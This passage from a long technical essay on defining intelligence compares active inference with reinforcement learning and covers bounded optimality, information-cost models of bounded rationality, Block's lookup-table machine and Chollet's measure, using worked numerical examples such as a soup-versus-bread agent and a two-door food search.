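A policy can be described by its state-action distribution at each step. Not every distribution is possible, because the agent can be in a state only as often as earlier states and actions lead there. These restrictions are linear equations, so any weighted average of two possible distributions is also possible. Dividing the probability of a state-action pair by the probability of the state recovers the policy.

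In these terms, expected free energy is a sum of fixed costs, each multiplied by a frequency, minus the entropy of the states at each step. The sum of costs is linear, like expected loss. The negative entropy is convex, so its value for a mixture is never higher than the average of its values for the parts. Expected free energy is therefore convex too, which makes the problem a convex Markov decision process. A mixture of two policies can score better than both, which can't happen when the objective is linear.

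Convexity also makes the problem manageable, because any policy that small changes cannot improve is optimal. But the ordinary Bellman equation no longer applies, since the benefit of visiting a state depends on how often the policy already visits it. Milosevic and colleagues solve this by giving the agent a temporary reward for each state. Up to a constant, the reward is the logarithm of the state's preferred probability minus the logarithm of its current frequency. The agent improves its policy for that reward with a standard reinforcement learning method, then recalculates the reward and repeats.

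If the agent currently has soup half the time, the temporary reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.470 for soup and ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = −0.916 for bread, so it moves towards soup. If it has soup 95% of the time, the rewards are −0.172 and 1.386, so it moves towards bread. At 80%, both rewards are zero and it stops changing. Milosevic and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, the gap between the best score found so far and the lowest possible score shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the number of repetitions.

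The proof covers a fixed number of steps. For an agent that runs indefinitely, we have to choose between the entropy at each step and the entropy of the long-run frequencies. Suppose an agent's preferences are 80% soup and 20% bread, and it repeats a cycle of four days of soup and one of bread. Its long-run frequencies match its preferences exactly, so the KL divergence is 0. But each day's meal is completely predictable, so the average of the daily divergences is 0.500.

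The problem is harder when the agent is learning, because its policy determines which data it collects, the data change its model, and the new model changes which policy is best. Milosevic and colleagues proved, under a smoothness assumption, that at least one policy remains unchanged by this cycle. They did not prove that the agent will find such a policy or that the resulting model will be accurate.

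### A sign about a coin

At the two doors, an agent that minimises expected loss accepts a loss of 0.1 to read the sign that shows where the food is. Suppose a second sign shows how a fair coin landed in another building, and reading it also adds 0.1 to the loss. The coin has nothing to do with the food, so reading both signs would raise the agent's expected loss from 0.1 to 0.2, and the agent ignores the second sign.

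Whether an active inference agent reads the coin sign depends on the scale of its losses. We can control that scale by dividing every loss by a number T, called the temperature, before converting losses to preferred probabilities. Raising the temperature makes these probabilities more nearly equal. Reading the sign adds 0.1 ÷ T to the cross-entropy and, if the coin is one of the hidden states in the agent's model, brings an information gain of 0.693 nats.

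| Temperature | Added cross-entropy | Information gain | Does the agent read about the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.693 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.693 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.693 | Yes |

The two sides are equal when T is 0.1 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.144. Above that temperature, the agent gives up a preferred outcome for information it cannot use. If someone tosses the coin again every day, the agent will make this trade every day. An agent with the same preferences but no coin in its model will never make it, so the behaviour also depends on what the model includes.

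### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Reinforcement learning can reproduce this curiosity if the reward may depend on the agent's beliefs. The agent still incurs a penalty of 0.1 ÷ T for reading the sign, but it also receives a reward equal to the expected fall in the entropy of its belief. At a temperature of 1, the net reward for reading is 0.693 − 0.1 = 0.593 if the agent knows nothing about the coin, 0.199 − 0.1 = 0.099 if it is already 95% sure of the result, and −0.1 if it already knows the result.

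A partially observable problem whose rewards depend on the agent's beliefs is called a ρ-POMDP. The Bellman equation applies if beliefs replace states, and the total reward is then linear in how often the agent takes each action while holding each belief. Milosevic and colleagues likewise note that adding a separate bonus for information keeps an objective linear.

So the coin sign distinguishes active inference from reinforcement learning only if rewards must depend on outcomes. In the soup example, by contrast, the agent has nothing to learn. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of choosing soup and bread, so no fixed rewards for the two make choosing soup 80% of the time and bread 20% the only best policy. A designer could reward the agent for keeping its past meals close to 80% soup, but that goal concerns the agent's record, and an agent that has only one meal could not pursue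 it.

### When the two agree

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) worked out when an active inference agent also maximises reward, assuming it already knows the rewards and how the environment behaves. Where the agent can see the state, they define expected free energy as the KL divergence between its predicted and preferred distributions over paths. If the agent prefers only the paths with the highest reward, choosing action sequences that minimise expected free energy also maximises reward.

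Lowering the temperature brings an agent closer to this limit. The soup agent's best share of soup is 80% at a temperature of 1, 94.1% at 0.5 and 99.6% at 0.25, but it stays below 100% at any temperature above zero. An agent deciding whether to read the coin sign, however, behaves exactly like an expected-loss agent at any temperature below 0.144, because it chooses between separate plans and cannot gain by mixing them.

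An agent with sharp preferences can still choose poor actions if it plans badly. The standard active inference scheme scores fixed sequences of actions, and Da Costa and colleagues found that it can guarantee the best actions only when the agent plans one step ahead. In the two-door example, the sequence "read the sign about the food, then open the left door" has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is worse than opening the left door at once. Reading the sign helps only if the agent can choose a door based on the message, which a fixed sequence doesn't allow.

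A separate bonus for information can still lead such an agent to the sign. But the sign about the food and the sign about the coin both provide 0.693 nats, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer the useful one.

The remedy is to plan recursively. In a version of active inference called sophisticated inference, the agent determines what it would do after each possible observation, starting from the last decision and working backwards. At the doors, it predicts that either message would lead it to the food, so it reads the sign. Da Costa and colleagues proved that this version can find the best actions over any finite number of steps, even when the agent cannot see the true state. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) reports experiments in which agents with policies, whose actions could depend on the state, did better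 than agents with fixed plans when the environment involved chance.

The choice of preferences also matters in practice. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) gave four agents different preferences for the same grid navigation task. Some had only a final goal, and others had intermediate goals too. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions affected the environment. Reward designers face the same trade-off when they add rewards for intermediate steps.

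### Which theory is the special case?

Supporters of active inference can describe reward maximisation as the limiting case where preferences become perfectly sharp. Reinforcement learning researchers can reply that active inference is ordinary reward maximisation plus a bonus for visiting varied states, which is how Milosevic and colleagues analyse it. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) places both in a family of inference problems that differ only in which entropies they add or subtract.

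These descriptions are compatible. Linear objectives are a special case of convex ones, so convex decision processes include both expected loss and the version of expected free energy that Milosevic and colleagues use. The two objectives are still not equal. Letting the temperature fall to zero turns expected free energy into expected loss, and adding curiosity to the reward brings it into reinforcement learning, but both steps change the objective.

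In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, chooses actions in a way that is mathematically equivalent to minimising expected free energy. They argue that this makes AIXI inherently curious.

They first give each action a probability proportional to exp(value), which makes the best action the most probable, and treat the average surprise of these actions as AIXI's objective. They then take Self-AIXI, a learning agent that predicts its own actions, and add a penalty for the KL divergence between the best policy and its own. The same divergence appears in a free energy that they write for actions and their results, alongside prediction error and the mutual information between actions and what follows. They relate this mutual information to empowerment, a measure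 of how much control an agent has over its future.

The conversion to probabilities preserves the order of the actions, but we could convert anything an agent maximises in the same way. It also discards how much reward the agent gets. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and the average surprise is 0.582. Values of 101 and 100 give the same figures. The average surprise therefore measures how undecided the agent is, and minimising it is a different aim from maximising reward. One of the steps to free energy is also approximate.

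The coin sign is a direct counterexample. An active inference agent at a temperature of 1 will give up some reward to read the sign, but AIXI will not once it is sure that the coin has no effect on its rewards, because it explores only to gain reward.

### What inference needs to become planning

Active inference treats planning as inference: the agent infers which actions fit its model and its preferences. This can produce wishful thinking, known as optimistic inference. Suppose a safe path has a loss of 1, and a risky path has a loss of either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The safe path is much better, with an expected loss of 1 rather than 5. But ordinary inference weighs each path by its average of exp(−loss), which is 0.368 for the safe path and 0.500 for the risky one, so it gives the risky path a probability of 58%. This happens because the calculation treats success as something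 the agent has already observed, which makes lucky outcomes more probable.

A planner has to take the odds as given. If it does, and all actions are equally likely beforehand, the free energy of a policy is its expected loss minus the entropy of its actions, plus a constant. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, June 2026) sets out which entropies to add or subtract to get from this free energy to planning with expected free energy. It combines earlier work on active inference with a correction that Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed in 2024.

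| Objective | Change to the free energy | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | None | Leaves a bonus for random actions |
| Cross-entropy planning | Add the entropy of actions, given the state | Removes that bonus, leaving expected loss |
| Risk-minimising planning | Also subtract the entropy of the next state, given the current state and action | Favours actions with varied results |
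| Planning with expected free energy | Also add twice the entropy of observations, given the state and the parameters, and subtract their entropy given the state alone | Discourages unclear observations and rewards learning about the parameters |

The parameters are fixed but unknown facts about the environment, such as which rocks are valuable. The changes in the last row combine a penalty for ambiguity with a reward for novelty, which is the expected information gain about those facts.

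Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, and a test of it is correct 90% of the time. The test result has an entropy of 0.693 if the agent does not know the rock's quality and 0.325 if it does. The net change is 2 × 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.043, a small reward for testing. If the test is correct only 80% of the time, the change is +0.308, a penalty. The change is zero when the test is correct about 89% of the time. The expected-loss agent at the doors would still accept some loss to read a sign that is right only 80% of the time.

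Under this version of expected free energy, the agent with soup and bread always has soup. Its action determines what it gets, so the entropy of the outcome given the action is zero and only expected loss remains. Under the version that Milosevic and colleagues use, the agent randomises 80/20 between the two, because that version also includes the variety in outcomes that comes from the agent's own random choices. The two papers were published a month apart and both derive planning from expected free energy, yet their agents behave differently in this very simple case. Whether active inference and reinforcement learning minimise the same thing therefore depends on which formula is used.

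### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections in three small environments with partly unknown layouts. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid hidden holes, and its sensors are less reliable for distant squares. It can use one step to run a scan that makes all its later observations almost perfectly clear.

RockSample has a 4 × 4 grid with three rocks in known positions, each of which may be good or bad. The agent can check a rock, but the reading is less reliable from further away. It can also sample a rock, for a reward or a penalty depending on whether the rock is good or bad, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, which has 25 possible layouts, the agent looks for gold while avoiding a pit and a monster. A breeze means a pit is nearby but does not show where, and a scan makes such clues clearer for one step only.

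The researchers ran each method 1,000 times in each environment. All the methods except ordinary inference included the correction for actions. One method, developed earlier by the same group, alternates between inferring a plan and updating the terms for information, and leaves out the reward for novelty.

| Method | Frozen Lake success | RockSample average reward | Good rocks collected | Wumpus World success |
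|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0% | 24.0% |
| Earlier alternating method | 95.6% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Planning with expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 98.7% | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, the last two methods both learned to scan, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error. Scanning permanently makes observations clearer, so a penalty for ambiguity is enough to encourage it. In RockSample, a check provides a single reading, and only the method with a reward for novelty made checks. The others went straight to the exit. In Wumpus World, the full method also did best, with a 95% confidence interval of 37.7% to 43.7%, compared with 21.4% to 26.6% for risk-minimising planning.

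These results show that the novelty term matters within this family of methods, but not that an agent needs it to collect rocks. All these agents hold their beliefs about the rocks fixed while planning, so they cannot foresee that a check would help them decide whether to sample. Without a separate reward for novelty, they give checking no value. An agent that used the Bellman equation over beliefs could account for the benefit of checking, as it does for the sign at the doors, but Nuijten and colleagues did not include such a planner in the comparison.

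Milosevic and colleagues' grid tests have a similar limitation. On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, their agent learned an accurate model faster than every rival, including one that used only rewards, and the difference was statistically significant over five runs. But the agents had no preferences among observations, so the reward-only agent had no reason to choose any particular action. The test shows that a drive for information helps an agent learn about its environment, but an agent with nothing to gain from learning would be expected to learn more slowly.

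### Comparisons on larger tasks

Da Costa and colleagues cite studies in which active inference often, but not always, matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at collecting rewards, with the clearest advantage in environments that kept changing. In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) are less positive about harder tasks, writing that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods and that researchers trying to use it had mostly rediscovered familiar ways of encouraging exploration.

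Their own method builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole range of returns an action might bring instead of only the average. They add a compact internal representation that groups similar situations, an idea they derive from active inference. They tested the method on 19 simulated control tasks involving soft robots and walking machines, including five that gave the agent only camera images.

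For each run, they ranked the methods by final return, with 1 as the best. Their method had an average rank of 1.6 on the soft-robot tasks, compared with 2.0 for the same algorithm without the part taken from active inference. The ranks were 1.5 and 2.6 on the control tasks without images, and 2.0 and 3.8 on those with images. Their method also needed about 12% more computing time. Ranks don't measure the size of the differences in return, though the learning curves include some clear improvements on difficult tasks.

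The comparison with the reduced algorithm is good evidence that the added part helps, but weak evidence for expected free energy as an objective, because the method does not calculate it. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explicit term for information gain, and their agent chooses actions based on average return. The agent even did better when they replaced a bonus for varied actions with random noise.

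## What changes when computation and memory are limited?

In the two-door example so far, reading a sign has added to an agent's loss, but thinking has not. Real agents spend time and energy on every decision. The best agent with unlimited computation is an ideal like AIXI, which nobody can build. When computation is limited, the best choice may be one that takes little time and energy to find. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that has to flee a predator. If the antelope compared every possible escape route, the predator would probably eat it first.

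Suppose there is no sign at the doors, but the agent can work out where the food is by studying footprints. It starts with a 50% chance of choosing the wrong door, and each minute of thought halves that chance.

| Minutes of thought | Chance of the wrong door | Expected loss if a minute adds 0.04 | Expected loss if a minute adds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
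| 2 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.183 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.191 | 1.231 |

An agent that waited for certainty would never act, so it has to accept some chance of a mistake. If each minute of thinking adds 0.04 to its expected loss, it should think for three minutes and accept a 6% chance of a mistake. If each minute adds 0.3, it should guess at once.

Researchers have proposed different ways to account for limited computation and memory. One is to look for the best program that a given machine can run. Another is to subtract a penalty for thinking from the benefit it brings. A third is to penalise the agent for departing from a default policy.

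### The best program for a given machine

In classical decision theory, a perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every moment. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian point out that no real program can do this outside trivial environments, because calculating takes time. AI researchers had often settled for programs that eventually find the action that would have been best when they started calculating. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.

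Russell and Subramanian instead propose bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility, averaged over a given set of environments. In terms of loss,

best program = the program with the lowest expected loss, among all the programs the machine can run.

The expected loss needs no separate term for thinking time, because the clock runs while the program computes, so any delay already affects the result. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, about 2 to the power of 67 million. At least one of these must have the best expected score in chess tournaments against a given group of opponents. Nobody knows which program it is, but the machine could run it, so the standard it sets is attainable by definition.

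Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for simple agents that run a sequence of decision rules. When time is up, the agent takes the action recommended by the best rule it has completed. In one example, the rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds, the agent should run the 7-second rule. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second rule has a 30% chance of finishing in time, which gives an expected reward of 0.21. The 5-second rule is then a better choice, because it has a 50% chance of finishing and an expected reward of 0.25.

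Even a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, in sufficiently complex environments, its worst-case performance on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. They show that a program can meet this standard under many kinds of time pressure by running, one after another, programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time.

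This was tested on a model of a mail-sorting machine, which has to deal with each letter before the next one arrives. The general program, run on a machine four times as fast, sorted more letters, and more accurately, than programs designed for particular arrival rates did on the original machine. Fourfold speed is a large advantage, but the result shows roughly how much extra computing power can make up for not knowing the deadlines.

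### Deciding how long to decide

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, counting what it loses by deliberating. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply a similar idea to the human mind. They assume that people make the best use of limited time and cognitive resources, and infer from this which mental strategies people are likely to use. An observer who ignored the loss from thinking would call the agent at the footprints irrational for stopping while it still had a 6% chance of being wrong.

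There is some evidence that people make this trade-off. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* analyses a large set of online games, using a chess engine to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking. It reports that the time players spent on a move reflected both the benefit of thinking and the disadvantage of using up the clock. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to reading. But people can take the drawbacks of thinking longer into account without making the best possible use of their resources.

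A researcher could also explain any mistake by assuming a suitable limit on computation or memory afterwards, just as a rock minimises every loss if its inability to move counts as a constraint. Lieder and Griffiths want to combine assumptions about rationality with psychologists' measurements of the mind's elementary operations. The explanation can then be refuted if the measurements show that the assumed limit is wrong.

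Penalising an agent for the time it spends thinking also leads to a regress. To know that three minutes is the right amount of time to spend on the footprints, the agent has to know how quickly its chance of error falls as it thinks. Working that out takes time, so the agent first has to decide how long to spend on it, and that decision also takes time. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best way to deliberate is often harder than solving the original problem.

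Comparing whole programs avoids the regress. Suppose half of all footprints are clear enough that a minute of thought reveals the right door, and the rest are too faint to help. Each minute of thought adds 0.1 to the loss. A program that always thinks for a minute has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. A program that first checks whether the prints are clear, and thinks only if they are, has an expected loss of 0.3 plus the loss from checking, so it does better only if checking adds less than 0.05. A program that first considers whether to check can be compared in the same way, because its expected loss already includes the loss from making that decision. The best program doesn't have to justify its own method. It may think too long about some footprints and too briefly about others, and still have the lowest loss on average.

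However, someone or something has to find the best program. Theorists who study people can attribute this search to evolution, but *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the adaptation problem evolution would have to solve is itself intractable. Roughly, this means that no method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. The result is a strong objection to assuming that human minds are bounded-optimal. It matters less for a comparative definition of intelligence, because an examiner can compare two existing programs without knowing the best possible one.

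### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and Braun measure the resources a decision uses by how far the agent departs from what it would have done without thinking. They start from physics, where confining a freely moving molecule to a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −ln p. They then show that any measure of the resources needed to narrow down possibilities must have this logarithmic form if it depends only on probability, is higher for less probable events, and adds up over successive steps.

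The average cost of changing a default policy into a new one is then the KL divergence between them, divided by a number B. A higher B means that the agent has more resources. The agent minimises

expected loss + KL divergence of its policy from the default ÷ B.

To find the best policy, give each action a weight equal to its default probability × exp(−B × loss), and let Z be the sum of the weights. Dividing each weight by Z gives a set of probabilities that we can call the target. Substituting these into the formula turns it into

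(KL divergence of the policy from the target − ln Z) ÷ B.

The agent cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the target. The probability of each action is therefore proportional to its default probability × exp(−B × loss).

Suppose the food is behind the left door and the agent could work this out by thinking. Opening the left door has a loss of 0, and opening the right door has a loss of 1. By default, the agent opens each door with probability 1/2.

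| B | Probability of the correct door | Expected loss | Cost of departing from the default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.137 |

As B approaches 0, the agent has too few resources to change its behaviour and keeps to its default. As B grows, the agent approaches the ordinary minimiser of expected loss. If its default is to open the right door 90% of the time, its expected loss is 0.768 when B is 1 and 0.057 when B is 5. Two agents with equal resources but different defaults can therefore perform very differently, and an examiner has to decide whether a bad default is a constraint or a lack of intelligence.

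Ortega and Braun recognise that solving this problem explicitly would bring back the regress, since minimising both the loss and the resources used is harder than minimising the loss alone. In their account, the agent tries options at random until its resources run out and keeps the best one it has found, without reasoning about its limits. The formula is an observer's description of the result. They illustrate the trade-off with repeated draws from the numbers 1 to 10. If each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, it is best to stop after about 35 draws, because further draws seldom improve on the highest number so far.

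They also interpret B as the number of options the agent tries, but this is only approximate. With the original default, an agent that tries five doors at random misses the correct one 3.1% of the time, whereas the formula gives 0.7% for B = 5. Ortega and Braun's theorem guarantees close agreement only for large numbers of tries, when both probabilities are nearly zero.

A more serious problem is that the KL divergence does not measure how hard a calculation is. Suppose the food is on the left if a certain 1,000-digit number is prime and on the right if it is not. Moving from a 50% default to certainty has a KL divergence of 0.693 nats, the same as if the agent only had to check whether the number was even. Russell and Subramanian's standard would distinguish the two tasks, because a program takes longer to test whether a number is prime than whether it is even. Ortega and Braun leave the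 connection with computing time and memory to future work.

Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) show in *Decision, Inference, and Information* that replacing the loss in Ortega and Braun's formula with expected free energy gives the rule for choosing actions in active inference, where the default represents the agent's habits. Expected free energy rewards information gain, while Ortega and Braun's agent values information only if it lowers the loss. Variational free energy also contains a KL divergence, but that one compares the agent's belief with the true posterior and does not involve its habits of action.

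The agent in the previous section had soup 80% of the time and bread 20%. Ortega and Braun's formula gives the same percentages if B = 1, the losses are the same, and the agent's default is to choose each half of the time. On their interpretation, the agent sometimes has bread because choosing carefully takes a lot of computation. If it gets more resources, so that B rises to 5, it has soup 99.9% of the time. On the other interpretation, the agent wants soup 80% of the time, so extra computing power would not change how often it has each. An experimenter could distinguish the two interpretations by giving the agent more time to choose.

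An earlier version of the theory, in Ortega and Braun's *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), assumes that a more probable event has a higher utility. An animal that usually goes hungry would then prefer hunger. The 2012 version is less vulnerable to this objection because its default describes how the animal behaves before it takes the gain or loss into account.

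### Do limits belong in the definition?

Pei Wang, who applied Carnap's criteria to definitions of intelligence before Chen did, defines intelligence as the ability of a system that processes information to adapt to its surroundings even though it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". The word "insufficient" is inexact because it does not specify how little knowledge or how few resources the system must have.

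Wang's definition explains why looking up answers seems less intelligent than working them out. Suppose a door is marked with 30 symbols, each black or white, and the food is behind it only if the number of black symbols is odd. A table of every possible pattern needs more than a billion entries, while a program that counts the black symbols needs a few lines. An agent with too little memory for the table has to find the rule or something like it.

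But under Wang's definition, an agent can stop being intelligent because it gains resources. Suppose an agent adapts well with little memory, and an engineer adds more until it has enough for every task it faces. It performs at least as well as before, yet it no longer meets the requirement that its knowledge and resources be insufficient. Wang's supporters can reply that no real agent ever has enough of either for an open-ended world. If so, every real agent meets the requirement, and it can't help us distinguish the intelligent ones.

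Bounded optimality also gives odd results as a definition of intelligence, because it measures how well an agent uses its machine rather than how well the agent performs. A thermostat that can run only four programs may well be running the best of them, while a supercomputer runs an excellent program that someone could still improve. Only the thermostat is then bounded-optimal, but nobody would call it more intelligent than the supercomputer.

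It therefore seems better to use limits when comparing agents than to require every intelligent agent to meet them. An examiner can report each agent's expected loss along with the resources it used. This does not always give a single ranking. If agent A has an expected loss of 0.30 after one second of thought and 0.28 after a minute, and agent B has 0.50 after one second and 0.05 after a minute, A does better when the limit is one second, but B does better when it is a minute. The examiner also has to choose which resources to count, since the table of symbols saves time but uses a lot of memory.

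### Agents inside the world they predict

All these proposals specify the agent's limits separately from its environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limits from the fact that an agent is part of its world. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid is infinite and can carry out any computation, so a finite group of cells could work as an agent that observes and acts at the group's edge. The grid is larger than any such group, so the agent can never store the whole state of its world.

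Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure called interactivity for such agents. It uses Kolmogorov complexity:

interactivity = complexity of the agent's future behaviour − its complexity given the agent's past behaviour.

Behaviour includes observations and actions. For example, if the shortest program for an agent's next 1,000 steps is 600 bits long, but only 150 bits long when it can use the agent's past, the interactivity is 450 bits. An agent scores close to zero if it repeats one action, because its future is simple, or if its actions look random and unrelated to its past, because the past does not help to predict them. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. The researchers proved that an agent's maximum interactivity has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity.

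No program can calculate interactivity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate it with prediction errors. They compare a predictor that stops learning with one that continues to learn from each step. If the first has a total error of 10 and the second has a total error of 4 over the same period, the approximate interactivity is 6. They proved that an agent seeking to maximise this quantity always does worse if it stops learning. This follows largely from the definition, since without further learning the two predictors are identical and the difference is zero.

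In the experiments, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to maximise its interactivity. Its predictor was linear, and its policy was a neural network with several layers. When the policy network was also linear, the agent sustained its interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. When the network used ReLU, a common nonlinear function, the agent's interactivity collapsed and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped much more.

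These results show that some networks have difficulty learning continually from a stream of data they generate themselves. They are weak evidence about intelligence, because the agents had no outside world and no task beyond interactivity. Maximising interactivity can also conflict with minimising expected loss. If the food is always behind the left door, an agent that has learned this does best by repeating the same action, which gives it almost no interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour that requires no more than that level, including behaviour that maximises reward, but their experiments do not test this.

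## Does low expected loss distinguish general intelligence from skill?

If the food is always behind the left door, an agent that has learned this can keep its loss at 0 by always turning left, but so can a device that only turns left. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) takes this comparison much further, describing a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour just by searching a list.

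A person can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who record every string that reads as a conversation in which one side replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers could write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

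Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man always scores a total of one point out of two, which few people could do against grandmasters, but he chooses none of the moves himself.

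If a sensible reply has a loss of 0 and any other reply has a loss of 1, the machine's expected loss is 0, however likely each question is. A definition based only on expected loss must therefore count the machine as intelligent. The same problem arises if the test includes physical behaviour. Block argues that an intelligent being could have eyes like film cameras, which can register only finitely many pictures in a given time. Programmers could then, in principle, list a suitable response to everything a body might sense, and a robot with that list would act as intelligently as a person in every situation.

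### Could such a table exist?

One reply is that the list would be too big to store. Suppose the person types 20 sentences during the hour, and each could be any of a million. That allows 10¹²⁰ different conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorisation the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour. "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines", a paper by the same author, answers that argument.

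If no such list can exist, then a real system that talks sensibly for an hour about anything must be doing more than retrieving stored answers, so its low loss is good evidence of intelligence. Block could still say that the machine is possible in principle, which is enough for a claim about what intelligence is. But the proposed definition includes "under constraints", and any realistic limit on memory excludes the full list, though not shorter ones. The answers to an exam with 1,000 questions fit on a phone, and a system that looks them up has the lowest possible loss on that exam.

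Another reply is that a lookup table fails on tasks for which nobody stored a response. Block considers the objection that his machine would not know the latest news, and answers that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe would not know it either. An examiner could not expose the machine by teaching it a new game either, because the list already contains every possible hour-long conversation in which someone teaches Aunt Bertha a game.

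Unfamiliar tasks therefore cannot reveal that a system is using a complete table, but such a table would be too large to exist. Any table small enough to exist has gaps, and an examiner can find them by asking questions that nobody prepared for.

The man between the two grandmasters would still pass, because they think about each new position for him. To catch him, the examiner has to cut him off from the grandmasters. More generally, an examiner needs to know what help a system has had, both before and during the test, and cannot learn this from good answers alone.

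### Chollet's measure

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. It argues that developers with unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge to build in, can make a system perform well on any task.

Chollet separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is the system, and a network it trains to play one game is a skill program. This distinction resolves the earlier ambiguity about whether "a process that minimises expected loss" means the training procedure or its result, because Chollet attributes intelligence to the procedure and calls the result a non-intelligent product.

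In his formula, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The formula averages this over the possible courses of training, then over the tasks. Training that does not reach the required skill contributes nothing, so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. The value is how much the examiner cares about the task, and it also has to put skills at different tasks on a common scale. Chollet accepts that this value is subjective.

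The other quantities use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program that performs a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. Priors are the share of this program that the system's initial state already supplies. If specifying the program takes only 800 more bits given the initial state, priors are 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task does not count.

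Experience is the sum of the relevant new information that training offers at each step, divided by the same 1,000 bits. Information the learner fails to absorb counts again each time it reappears, but once absorbed, its repetitions count as zero. The measure therefore penalises slow learners but not repetitive lessons.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing for someone who has both the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. If 600 of the 1,000 bits are missing, the difficulty is 0.6. (Chollet's wording describes this as the share that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, which also fits his examples.)

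Suppose systems A and B each start with 200 of the 1,000 bits, and the training examples contain another 200. A learns these the first time it sees the examples. B learns nothing the first three times and everything the fourth, so it has 800 bits of experience. System C has the whole program stored from the start. All three reach an expected loss of 0.1. For simplicity, we can set value × skill to 1.

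| System | Final expected loss | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast learner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| B, slow learner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C, stored solution | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final loss does not distinguish the three systems, but Chollet's measure does. C, which works like Block's machine, scores 0 because it can do the task without generalising.

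### Is the shortest rule the best one?

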